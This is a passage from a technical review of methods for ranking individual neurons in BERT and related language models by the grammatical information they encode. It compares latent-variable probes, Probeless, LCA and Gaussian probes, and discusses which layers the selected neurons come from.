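In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022; AAAI 2023), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption. They trained a linear probe on a different random set of neurons at each step, with all other inputs set to zero. The resulting weights work with many different sets, so a greedy search can reuse them without retraining. The linear probe used in LCA is the special case in which every training step uses all the neurons.

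The method treats the set C as a latent variable, a quantity that the model includes but nobody observes. The probability of a value is an average over all possible sets:

p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | C, h) p(C)

Stańczak and colleagues made every set equally probable in advance. The sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, about 10²³¹, so they replaced its logarithm with a lower bound that they could estimate by sampling. Let q(C) be a distribution from which it is easy to draw sets. For each word,

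log Σ_C p(v, C | h) ≥ E_q[log p(v, C | h)] + H(q)

The inequality holds because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If the probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 from one set and 0.1 from another, the average probability is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms gives the logarithm of 0.3. Training on the bound therefore penalises the probe heavily for sets on which it fails. H(q), the entropy of q, discourages q from concentrating on a few sets. Stańczak and colleagues multiplied this term by 0.01, which improved the results slightly.

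Each training step draws five sets of neurons from q. It adjusts the probe's weights to predict better from them, and adjusts q to favour neurons from the sets that predicted well. Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of q. In both, each neuron d has a trainable positive weight w_d.

Poisson sampling includes each neuron independently, with probability w_d / (1 + w_d). This is fast, but it gives little control over the size of the set. If every weight is 1, the average size is 384 and almost every set has between 340 and 430 neurons, so the probe would practically never train on a set of ten.

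Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a size k, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a set of that size with a probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights. About one draw in 15 has 50 neurons or fewer, so the probe regularly trains on small sets. The calculation is slower, though, because computing the entropy takes time proportional to the square of the number of neurons instead of the number itself.

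### How the probes compare

Stańczak and colleagues tested the probes on m-BERT with 29 combinations of language and attribute, from Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. For each size below 768, they drew 100 random sets of neurons and computed the normalised mutual information. The averages were:

| Neurons in the set | Conditional Poisson | Poisson | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
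| 10 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −413.80 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1,067.08 |

The Gaussian probe's averages look worse than its typical performance because a few very poor results dominate them. The conditional Poisson probe beat it in only 58% of comparisons at 50 neurons, and in half at 10 neurons. The Gaussian probe was also the most accurate of the four up to 250 neurons, with 80% of words correct at 50 neurons against 73% for conditional Poisson. Stańczak and colleagues attribute its strength on small sets to its curved decision boundaries, which a linear probe can't produce. But the Gaussian probe is far too confident when it is wrong, so at 250 neurons it averaged −61.70 even though it got 88% of words right.

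The linear column shows the problem with training a probe on all its inputs and then setting some to zero. The linear probe is the best of the four with all 768 neurons and the worst with ten. This comparison doesn't test LCA's ranking, however, because the sets were chosen at random, not by weight. When Stańczak and colleagues let each probe choose its own neurons greedily, the Gaussian probe scored slightly higher than conditional Poisson for very small sets. Conditional Poisson did far better for larger sets, and it beat the linear probe at every size they tried.

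Because it shares one set of weights across all sets of neurons, the latent-variable probe misses a good deal of the information in small sets. For six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues trained a new probe for every set, which took hours for a single attribute instead of minutes. With 50 random neurons, the retrained probes reached 0.36 and the conditional Poisson probe 0.21. With 500, they reached 0.79 and 0.77. Counts based on the latent-variable probe will therefore tend to overstate how many neurons an attribute needs.

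Adding a hidden layer to the conditional Poisson probe raised its score with 50 neurons from 0.21 to 0.26, though part of the gain could come from the probe memorising words.

Stańczak and colleagues recommend the Poisson version for large experiments because it is faster, and their group used it in a study of 43 languages. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, applied it to the multilingual model BLOOM at several stages of training, choosing 50 neurons for each attribute and language. They also made memorisation harder by keeping all forms of a word, such as *eat* and *ate*, in the same part of the data, so that the probe was not trained on any form of a test word.

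## Ranking neurons without a probe, and comparing the rankings

LCA, the Gaussian probe and the latent-variable probe all use a trained classifier to rank neurons, so a weakness in the classifier can distort the ranking. In a 2021 paper, presented at ICLR in 2022, Antverg and Belinkov proposed Probeless, which ranks neurons without a classifier. They compared it with LCA and the Gaussian method and found that the usual way of testing a ranking can be badly misleading.

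### Differences between averages

Probeless calculates a neuron's average activation for each value of an attribute and scores the neuron by how far apart these averages are. If q_v is the average for value v, the score is

r = Σ |q_v − q_v′|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The neurons are then sorted from the highest score to the lowest. For an attribute with two values, such as tense in English, the score is simply the difference between the two averages.

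Take three neurons and an attribute with three values:

| Neuron | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The ranking is A, B, C. Neuron A comes first although its average is the same for masculine and neuter words, while B has a different average for each gender. With three values, the score is twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle average doesn't affect it.

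When a property has many values, the formula favours neurons that divide them into two large groups. Suppose a neuron has one average for 22 of the 44 part-of-speech tags and a different one for the other 22. The averages then differ in 22 × 22 = 484 pairs of tags. If a neuron's average is different for just one tag, only 43 pairs differ, so the gap must be about 11 times as large to give the same score. LCA ranks such neurons higher, because it puts the best neuron for every tag at the top of its list.

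Probeless is very fast because it only takes averages and sorts them. It also gives near-copies nearly the same score, which avoids the arbitrary choice between them that makes LCA's weights unstable, but the top of the list can fill up with copies. It ignores how much activations vary around their averages, so a neuron with averages of 0 and 2 scores 2 whether its activations stay within 0.1 of those averages or vary by 10. It also gives a score of zero to a neuron with the same average for both tenses, even if combining that neuron with another would greatly improve a prediction.

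### What happens when a neuron's scale changes

The size of a neuron's activations affects the three methods differently. Suppose a neuron's activations average 0 for present-tense verbs and 2 for past-tense verbs, with a variance of 1 for both. Multiplying all its activations by a constant c, say 10, doesn't change the information the neuron carries, because dividing by 10 would restore the original numbers.

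| Measure | Original neuron | Neuron × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless score | 2 | 20 |
| Weight in a linear probe without penalties | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian probability of past tense for the same verb | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If a neuron's activations are multiplied by c, its Probeless score grows by a factor of c because both averages do. Its linear weight shrinks by the same factor, since a weight of w/c on cx contributes as much as a weight of w on x. For a Gaussian classifier fitted by maximum likelihood, which means using the mean and covariance of the training words, both densities fall by a factor of c, so their ratio stays the same. The prior that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added should not change this, because its variances come from the data.

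Scaling up a neuron's activations therefore moves it up the Probeless ranking and down a ranking by unpenalised weights. LCA's penalties, however, favour neurons with large activations, because these need only small weights and so incur small penalties. If a layer had two copies of a neuron, one ten times larger than the other, a probe with only an L1 penalty would put all its weight on the larger copy.

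This problem affects BERT because LayerNorm standardises each token's vector as a whole but then multiplies every neuron by a separate learned factor, so some neurons vary much more than others. In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that choosing neurons by how well they predict would be more robust than choosing them by weight, which is sensitive to correlated neurons, variance and regularisation.

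### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers had usually tested a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same kind of probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov object that the resulting accuracy depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking. A strong probe can do well even with badly chosen neurons, and a mediocre probe can beat it if the ranking is good enough.

To separate the two, they tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They used m-BERT and annotated text in nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The annotations covered 13 attributes, including part of speech, number, tense, gender and case, though no language had all 13. They examined layers 2, 7 and 12 separately, which gave 156 configurations, each a combination of language, attribute and layer.

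For each configuration they used seven rankings: Probeless, LCA, Gaussian, the reverse of each, and a random one. They tested all 14 combinations of ranking and probe on sets of up to 150 neurons. A reversed ranking starts with the neurons that the method considers least useful, so it should do worse than a random one.

Antverg and Belinkov modified LCA slightly to sort neurons by their average absolute weight across all values, instead of merging a separate list for each value. They found that this worked better in early experiments. Their ranking may be the same as the plain weight magnitude that did badly in Durrani and colleagues' zeroing test, but that test kept the original probe, whereas Antverg and Belinkov trained a probe for each set of neurons.

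### Three patterns of accuracy

Antverg and Belinkov used a clustering algorithm to sort the 156 configurations into three groups, a number they fixed in advance. In almost half of the configurations, as one would expect, every ranking in its proper order beat the random ranking, which beat every reversed one.

In a second group, the Gaussian probe did so well that the ranking hardly mattered beyond a certain number of neurons. With random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, it was more accurate than the linear probe with the top neurons from LCA. Testing each ranking only with its own probe would have made the Gaussian ranking look much better, when most of the advantage came from the probe.

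The remaining configurations showed the opposite. The Gaussian probe's accuracy soon levelled off or fell. The linear probe did better with neurons chosen at random or from a reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking. Antverg and Belinkov's explanation is that, for some attributes, few or none of the informative neurons have Gaussian activations. They found very similar patterns in XLM-R, another multilingual model.

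Most of the part-of-speech configurations were in the group where the Gaussian probe did exceptionally well, probably because of memorisation. Closed-class words such as pronouns and determiners are the easiest to memorise. Antverg and Belinkov had dropped values with fewer than 100 word types, which mostly removed such words, but they report that these words still made up a large portion of the part-of-speech data.

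The Gaussian probe can memorise much more than a linear probe because it has many more parameters. For 150 neurons, it estimates 150 averages and 11,325 variances and covariances for each value, while a linear probe has 150 weights and a constant. In every configuration, the Gaussian probe's selectivity was lower than the linear probe's once the set of neurons was large enough, whichever ranking was used to choose them. High accuracy on part of speech is therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian method has found the right neurons.

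All three methods still tend to rank informative neurons above uninformative ones. In most configurations, each probe was more accurate with neurons taken in ranked order than with random neurons, and least accurate with the ranking reversed.

### Why the best ranking depends on the size of the set

Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same probe for each. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but less accurate for larger sets. The Probeless ranking gave decent results, though usually worse than the other two. It did best when they changed the selected neurons inside the model.

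The Gaussian method probably does better on small sets because its greedy search picks each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen, so the first few tend to complement each other. LCA's weights come from a probe that uses all 768 neurons at once, and a neuron that is useful in that full set may add little to a set of ten. Memorisation by the Gaussian probe cannot explain the difference, because the linear probe made the predictions.

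Antverg and Belinkov say the Gaussian ranking falls behind for larger sets of neurons because the greedy search becomes more likely to miss the best set and tends to pass over informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian. LCA makes no assumption about how activations are distributed.

The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one for six of the seven rankings with 10 neurons, and for five with 50 or 150. Stańczak and colleagues also measured higher accuracy for the Gaussian probe on random sets of neurons. But when each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with 10 and 50 neurons, and the linear probe was more accurate with 150.

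In a March 2026 review, *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara still treat high accuracy from a small set of top neurons as a sign that the ranking is good. The 156 configurations show that this accuracy means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on random neurons.

### A test with retrained probes on BERT

In 2023, Durrani and colleagues compared LCA with Probeless on BERT itself, ranking all 9,984 neurons from the 13 layers together. They took the top 5% for part of speech and for semantic tags, which label word meanings, and the top 10% for chunking, which marks the phrases in a sentence. Then they trained a new linear probe on the selected neurons. They did the same for equally large random sets:

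| Task | Neurons | LCA | Probeless | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 499 | 95.92% | 95.45% | 94.12% |
| Semantic tags | 499 | 92.18% | 90.87% | 90.01% |
| Chunking | 999 | 94.99% | 90.36% | 92.57% |

For part of speech, the two rankings are only half a point apart, and random neurons come close to both. For chunking, LCA leads by 4.6 points, and Probeless does worse than random selection.

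An uninformative ranking would do about as well as a random one, so something else must have hurt Probeless on chunking. It may have selected near-copies from neighbouring layers. If a coordinate has very different averages for two tags at layer 6, it will often have them at layers 5 and 7 as well, and Probeless will rank all three highly. Its 999 neurons may then contain less distinct information than 999 random ones. Differences in scale between layers could have a similar effect by filling the list with neurons from the layers where activations vary most.

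The test also favours LCA. The new probe is linear and uses the penalties that Durrani and colleagues had chosen for LCA. They also chose the size of each set by adding neurons from the LCA ranking until accuracy came within one point of the full probe's. LCA therefore finds good neurons for this kind of probe, but Probeless might do relatively better with another probe or set size.

### Comparing rankings by agreement

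Rankings can also be compared without a probe, by checking whether different methods pick the same neurons. Antverg and Belinkov counted how many neurons their rankings shared in the top 100 of 768. Two random lists would share 13 on average, and three would share fewer than two. In every configuration, the three methods shared more neurons than expected by chance. LCA and Probeless usually overlapped the most.

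Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, turned agreement into a score. They compared six methods:

- LCA, Probeless and the Gaussian method.
- Lasso and Ridge, which rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe, as LCA does, but with only the L1 penalty or only the L2 penalty.
- IoU, or intersection over union, which marks the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. It divides the number of marked words that have the tag by the number of words that are marked, have the tag, or both.

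They ran the methods on BERT-base and two related models, one layer at a time. For each of 20 part-of-speech tags, they compared words that had the tag with an equal number of other words, and took the 10, 30 and 50 top-ranked neurons.

AvgOverlap, the simpler of their two agreement measures, calculates the overlap of two methods as Blicharz and Grunwald did for two fits. If two methods each select 50 neurons and share 30, they select 70 different neurons in total, so their overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. A method's score is its average overlap with the other methods.

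NeuronVote also considers the order of the neurons. Every method except the one under test gives points to its top neurons, with more points for higher positions. Adding up the points produces a consensus list, and the score is the overlap between that list and the neurons of the method under test. For part of speech in BERT, the NeuronVote scores were:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
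| Probeless | 0.497 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| LCA | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.391 |
| Lasso | 0.496 | 0.545 | 0.395 |
| Ridge | 0.332 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| IoU | 0.343 | 0.380 | 0.348 |
| Gaussian | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.183 |
| Random | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless is the most consistent method. In BERT, its lead depends on the last layer, where the scores of LCA and Lasso drop sharply. LCA scored slightly higher than Probeless at nine of the 13 layers, and their averages over all 13 are almost identical, at about 0.53. In pairwise comparisons, Probeless overlapped with LCA by up to 66% and with Lasso by up to 55%, and LCA overlapped with Lasso by up to 64%. Ridge overlapped with no other method by more than 29%, and the Gaussian method overlapped little with any of them.

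### Why agreement is not correctness

Fan and colleagues assume that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others. They acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote the rest. This is a serious concern because three of the six methods, LCA, Lasso and Ridge, are the same linear probe with different penalties. When Lasso was the only voter, LCA scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449. When any of the other three methods was the only voter, Probeless scored higher than LCA, by at most 0.06.

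Even Probeless and the probes with an L1 penalty are not fully independent. If a linear probe starts with all its weights at zero and is trained on equally many words with and without a tag, a small change to one weight can reduce the prediction loss at a rate proportional to the difference between that neuron's two averages, which is its Probeless score. If the L1 penalty is so strong that only one weight can differ from zero, that weight will belong to the neuron that Probeless ranks first. The two rankings can diverge under weaker penalties, but some of their agreement probably follows from how the methods are defined.

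A method can also get a low agreement score because it has found different neurons that are just as good. The Gaussian search avoids adding copies of neurons it already has, while Probeless ranks the copies next to each other, so the search will agree less with the other methods even when its choices are sound. Fan and colleagues link its low score to the finding that the Gaussian probe memorises, but that is a fault of the probe rather than of the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets of neurons, even when a linear probe made the predictions.

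The two kinds of test also give different results for Ridge. Fan and colleagues trained plain linear classifiers on the selected neurons in BERT, and Ridge did best of the four methods they reported. With 100 neurons, it reached 98% accuracy, compared with 96% for Probeless and 92% for random neurons. They attribute this to the classifier being biased towards rankings made by similar probes. That may be right, but Lasso also comes from a similar probe, and it beat Probeless by only one point with 30 or 50 neurons and did not beat it with 70 or 100.

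Fan and colleagues also tried a variant of Probeless that divides the difference between the averages by the neuron's range of activations. This removes the effect of scale, because multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies both the difference and the range by 10. In BERT, the variant had a lower agreement score than Probeless (0.476 versus 0.550 for layer 6), perhaps because the other methods are sensitive to scale too.

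### Sentence pairs that differ in one property

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, combine several rankings in one score. They examined BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties, such as *The river flows swiftly* and *The river flowed swiftly* for tense. These pairs and a control set of unrelated sentences make up the LDSP-10 dataset.

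Only some of the dataset concerns grammar in the sense used here. It covers tense, definiteness and voice (active or passive), but not part of speech, gender or case. Its "quantity" property is not grammatical number, because the example pair replaces *two cookies* with *several cookies*, and both are plural. The study also represents each sentence with one vector, the average of its token vectors at the final layer, so it cannot show which word carries the information or how the layers differ.

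Karwa and Singh score each neuron with a weighted sum of three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a weight of 0.6, measures how consistently the neuron's activation rises or falls from the first sentence of a pair to the second.
- Mutual information, with a weight of 0.2, measures how much the activation reveals about which of the two sentences it came from.
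- The neuron's weight in a logistic regression, a linear classifier, also counts for 0.2. The method repeatedly removes the least important neurons, and those it removes get zero.

Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 leaves the first two measures unchanged, so scale doesn't affect most of the score. A small shift that occurs in nearly every pair can also count for more than a large but erratic one, whereas Probeless would favour the large shift.

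To test the scores, Karwa and Singh trained logistic regressions on a growing number of top-scoring neurons until they reached 95% of the accuracy obtained with all 768. In BERT, this took 11 neurons for tense, 25 for definiteness and 30 for voice. In GPT-2, it took 76 for tense but only one for voice, and in MPNet, 17 for tense and 263 for voice.

The results for definiteness show that a high score can be misleading. Neuron 180 had the maximum score of 1.0, yet the classifier needed 24 more neurons to reach the target. The score is relative to the other neurons for the same property, so 1.0 means only that no neuron did better on any of the three measures. Since the pairs replace *the* with *a* or the reverse, the neuron may also be responding to one of these words rather than to definiteness in general.

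For tense, Karwa and Singh also trained a classifier on the top 25 neurons from the control set. The sentence pairs in that set are unrelated, so these neurons should be essentially arbitrary, but the classifier still distinguished present from past with 91.5% accuracy. A classifier trained on the 11 neurons chosen for tense reached about 95%.

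## Which layers the selected neurons come from

Most of the evidence about where BERT's grammatical neurons lie comes from LCA, because Durrani and colleagues used it to rank the neurons of all 13 layers together. In 2020, they took the smallest group of top-ranked neurons on which a new probe did nearly as well as a probe on all 9,984, and counted how many came from each layer. They compared BERT with three other models, including XLNet, which has layers of the same number and width but learns by predicting the words of a sentence in varying orders. In 2023, they added RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained longer on more text.

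### From suffixes to syntax

The simplest task in the 2023 article is to predict which of 58 suffixes, such as *-s*, a word has. Part-of-speech tagging is the next simplest. The 73 semantic tags mark the kind of meaning a word has, such as a person, a location or a month. The 1,272 CCG (combinatory categorial grammar) supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, *the* in *the city* has the tag NP/N because it combines with a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. Assigning these supertags correctly is almost the same as parsing the sentence.

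In BERT, the suffix neurons lie mostly in the first two layers. The semantic-tag neurons come from every layer, with the most in layers 4 to 7 in the 2020 paper. The CCG neurons are also spread over the whole network, but more come from the higher layers than from the lowest. Most chunking neurons come from the middle and higher layers.

The 2023 article presents its counts as bar charts. The top of each chart's scale is roughly the height of the tallest bar, which is the number of neurons from the layer that contributes most:

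| Task | Neurons selected | Even share per layer | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | not given | not given | 350 | 600 | 300 |
| Part of speech | 499 | 38 | 80 | 200 | 140 |
| Semantic tags | 499 | 38 | 60 | 160 | 70 |
| CCG supertags | about 1,500 | 115 | 175 | 500 | 200 |

In BERT, only the suffix neurons are clearly concentrated in one layer. That layer contributes 350 of them, and if every layer contributed as many, the selected set would contain 4,550 neurons, nearly half of the network. For the other three tasks, the leading layer contributes only about one and a half to two times an even share.

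Part of the shift towards higher layers for syntax may come from the probes, because their penalties differed between tasks. The 2020 paper set λ₁ and λ₂ by search. For BERT, the values were the same for semantic tags as for part of speech, but much smaller for CCG (0.00001 and 0.000001).

XLNet's selected neurons are much more concentrated in particular layers than BERT's. For part of speech, semantic tags and CCG, the layer that contributes the most neurons supplies more than four times an even share. The part-of-speech and semantic neurons come mainly from the low layers, though hardly any come from layer 0, and the CCG neurons come mainly from the last layer. The penalties can't explain the difference between the models, since the search chose the same values for both on all three tasks.

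RoBERTa falls between the two. Its part-of-speech neurons come mostly from low layers, though few are from layer 0, and the higher layers contribute some too. Its suffix neurons are most numerous in the bottom layers but appear throughout the network. According to the 2023 article, the final layer contributes the majority of the CCG neurons in both XLNet and RoBERTa. "Majority" here seems to mean the largest share, not more than half, since the tallest bar in the charts is about 500 of 1,500 neurons for XLNet and 200 of 1,500 for RoBERTa.

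### Two accounts of part of speech in BERT

The two papers describe the part-of-speech result for BERT differently. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues wrote that neurons for part of speech and word meaning come mainly from the lower layers in most cases, but that BERT is an exception because its top-ranked neurons are spread over every layer. ELMo's part-of-speech neurons also came from every layer, although it has only three.

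Durrani and colleagues (2023) write that part of speech, like suffixes, is captured mainly in the initial layers, and that BERT follows the general pattern. They later write that most of BERT's layers contributed to its top part-of-speech neurons. When discussing fine-tuning, they describe the information in BERT as evenly distributed.

The bar chart fits the 2020 description better. The tallest bar is about 80 neurons, while an even spread of the 499 neurons over 13 layers would put about 38 in each. Even if layers 0 and 1 both reached 80, they would hold 160 neurons, about a third of the total, compared with 15% under an even spread. The neurons must come from at least six layers, because five bars of 80 make only 400. The selected neurons may therefore be moderately concentrated in the lower layers, but most lie above the first two.

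The change in wording probably doesn't reflect new measurements. Both papers report the same accuracies for BERT when the probe keeps only the top fifth, a random fifth or the bottom fifth of the neurons, so they seem to describe the same ranking. However, the 2023 count covers 499 neurons instead of 400.

Durrani and colleagues conclude from the even spread that every layer of BERT has neurons that specialise in particular properties. The counts would also fit another explanation, that LCA selects near-copies of the same signal from several layers. XLNet's layers, like BERT's, add to the vector they receive, yet its selected neurons are much more concentrated in certain layers. Near-copies therefore can't fully explain BERT's even spread unless XLNet's coordinates change more from layer to layer than BERT's do.

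LCA's penalties favour neurons with large activations, so a layer with larger activations overall could contribute more neurons without containing more information about grammar.

A layer with few selected neurons may still contain plenty of information about grammar. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained whole-layer probes on 25 models, including BERT-base, and found that the probes could predict a word's inflection at every depth.

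### The layers of single tags

LCA's ranking for each tag shows which layer contributes the most neurons for that tag. For both adjectives and the semantic tag for locations, this is layer 0 in BERT and layer 1 in XLNet and RoBERTa. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the models may identify such common classes from the word alone.

BERT's layer-0 neurons can respond to *famous* as a typical adjective, but they can't indicate whether *light* is an adjective, a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, because neighbouring words don't affect them yet. A probe needs neurons from higher layers to separate these uses.

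Neurons for foreign words are in the highest layers. Both papers give layer 13 for BERT, which has no such layer if the embedding layer is layer 0. The 2020 paper also gives layer 7 for a seven-layer version of ELMo and layer 3 for the original three-layer version. These numbers make sense if the layers are numbered from 1, so the foreign-word neurons in BERT are probably in the last layer, which is layer 12 when counting from 0. Both papers give layer 11 for XLNet, and the 2023 article gives the same for RoBERTa. The papers seem to mix two numbering systems, since the layer 0 given for adjectives must come from a count that starts at 0.

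In several models, the neurons selected for foreign words lie near the top, but the tag is rare, and LCA's rankings are probably least reliable for rare tags. The two papers do not discuss why the models might need so many layers to identify a foreign word. One possible reason is that spelling alone is often not enough. For example, *die* is both an English verb and a German article.

The leading layer differs between models for other tags, including personal pronouns, plural nouns and one of the semantic tags for events. The result for plural nouns is surprising, because English usually marks them with an ending, and suffix neurons are in the lower layers of all the models. The leading layer can also be misleading for tags with few neurons. If a tag has 20 neurons spread over 13 layers, the leading layer might have only three or four of them.

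### What individual neurons respond to

The words that activate a neuron most strongly do not always fit its label, as *creates* showed for BERT's *-ing* neuron at layer 0, number 249. Durrani and colleagues list the top words of three more BERT neurons:

| Neuron | Property | Top five words |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 343 | year | 1897, 1918, 1901, 1920, Alam |
| Layer 5, neuron 618 | number | 360, 370, 712, 14.24, 550 |
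| Layer 6, neuron 132 | person | Nick, Manie, Troy, Sam, Leith |

*Alam* is not a year. The number neuron has no such errors, but its label may be too broad. The Penn tag for numbers also covers words such as *seven*, while all five of the neuron's top words consist of digits, so it may respond to digits and hardly at all to spelled-out numbers.

Some examples from the other models suggest that neurons in low layers respond to a word's ending. XLNet's neuron 585 in layer 1 is supposed to identify third-person singular verbs. Its top words are *achieves*, *drops*, *installments*, *steps*, *lapses* and *refunds*. *Installments* can only be a noun, but it also ends in *-s*. In RoBERTa, a neuron for *-ing* verb forms in layer 2 responds most strongly to *exciting*, which is usually an adjective. The ending doesn't fully explain the RoBERTa neuron's responses, because *bonuses* is also among its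 top five words.

The same RoBERTa neuron, number 750, is in layer 2 in the list of top words but in layer 1 in a separate illustration, which highlights *trying* and *considering*. One of the layer numbers could be a mistake, but the same coordinate could well respond to *-ing* forms in both layers, which would mean the signal persists between them.

Durrani and colleagues chose these lists as illustrations, so they do not show how often a top-ranked neuron has a clear meaning. The lists also cover only the highest activations. A neuron that responds most strongly to five past-tense verbs may respond moderately to thousands of other words, and the probe uses those moderate activations too.

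### Whether the early layers rebuild split words

Durrani and colleagues use the way BERT splits words to explain why the suffix and part-of-speech neurons lie in the lower layers. In their view, the first layers rebuild the word structure that the split destroyed.

This can't be true of layer 0, where no information has passed between tokens yet. The suffix neurons in that layer have a simpler explanation that doesn't require any rebuilding. When BERT splits a word, as in *un*, *hurried*, *ly*, the probe gets the vector of the last sub-word, so it can read the suffix directly. When BERT keeps a word whole, as with *walked*, the vector for that vocabulary entry can contain information about the ending, which BERT could have learned from the contexts in which the word occurs.

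One test would be to run LCA separately on words that BERT keeps whole and words that it splits. If the early layers contribute many neurons because they rebuild words, that pattern should be much weaker for whole words. Another test would be to represent split words by their first sub-word. The vector for *un* at layer 0 contains no information about *-ly*, so the probe would have to use neurons from layers where attention has moved that information to *un*. Durrani and colleagues report neither test.

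Later research on other models gives some support to the idea of rebuilding words from their pieces. Researchers now call this process detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2, a text-generating model with 32 layers, normally keeps whole. For example, *cats* might become *ca* and *ts*. At each layer, they checked whether the vector for the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to any other embedding. The match rate rose after layer 4 and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15.

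Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, went further by changing the activations. They looked for pairs of split words that shared a piece but differed in how similar the final vector was to the vector for the whole word. When Llama 2 processes *poor* as *po* and *or*, the two vectors are very similar, but when it processes *error* as *err* and *or*, they are much less similar. They then copied the output of a single attention component from the run on *poor* into the run on *error* and measured how far the final vector moved towards that of *poor*.

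Copying the attention output in the second transformer layer had the largest effect, closing 53% of the gap. A matching experiment on pairs with the same first piece, such as *fo-lder* and *fo-od*, showed that the feed-forward block in that layer combines the incoming information with the last piece. Copying that block's output also closed 53% of the gap. In two-word phrases such as *the cat* and *a cat*, copying the attention output closed only 6%, so the effect is much stronger when the pieces belong to one word.

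Busigin and Pinter found these two steps in all 12 models they tested, but the number of layers varied with how a model represents position. Models that rotate the attention queries and keys to encode position took 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap, while models that learn a separate vector for each position took 5 to 10. BERT also learns position vectors, and if it behaves like the second group, it would take 5 to 10 of its 12 layers, which does not fit the concentration of suffix neurons in layers 0 and 1.

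The comparison is indirect, because these models generate text from left to right, whereas BERT's attention covers the words on both sides. The experiments also measured whether a model recovers the identity of the whole word, which requires more than recognising a suffix or a past tense. Li and Subramani's English results also suggest that the early layers don't have to rebuild a word before its inflection becomes readable. Their linear probes, which also used the last sub-word, predicted inflection with an accuracy between about 0.9 and 1.0 throughout the layers. If rebuilding had to come first, accuracy should start low and then rise.

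### English, German and French

To compare languages, Durrani and colleagues labelled English, German and French news text with an automatic part-of-speech tagger. They ran LCA on m-BERT, XLM-R, and a separate BERT-type model for each language. They again selected 5% of the neurons, so an even split would still put about 38 in each layer.

In m-BERT, the selected neurons are distributed across layers similarly for all three languages, with more in the lower layers. The layer with the most selected neurons contributes about 80 for English, 70 for German and 60 for French. The neurons are no more concentrated in the lower layers than in the English BERT, where the layer with the most contributes up to about 90 on the same kind of text. The distributions in XLM-R are much the same, with 70 to 80 neurons from the layer with the most.

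The models trained on one language differ more. FlauBERT, the French model, is the most concentrated, with about 160 neurons from its leading layer, or four times an even share. The small French tag set (13 tags, compared with 44 for English and 52 for German) does not explain this, because m-BERT had the same 13 tags and the flattest profile of all. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the cause is training, since FlauBERT did not learn to judge whether one sentence follows another, and the German model had to predict whole words instead of separate sub-words. They did not test this by training models that differ in only one respect.

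They also ran LCA on a syntactic task, predicting the grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject. The neurons for this task come mainly from layers 4 and 5 in all three languages. CCG supertags are also syntactic, but their neurons tend to come from the last layers in English, so syntactic neurons are not concentrated at one depth in these models. The probe's inputs also differ between the two tasks, since predicting a relation requires the vectors of both words.

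Two languages can have similar profiles across layers without sharing the same neurons. For example, English and German could each have 60 part-of-speech neurons in layer 2 of m-BERT, with none in common.

### Neurons found without preset labels

Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, looked for patterns without choosing a label in advance. They fed 82 million English sentences to BERT-base, kept the 10,000 that activated each neuron most strongly on average, and searched these for frequent words and part-of-speech patterns. They left out layer 0, leaving 9,216 neurons.

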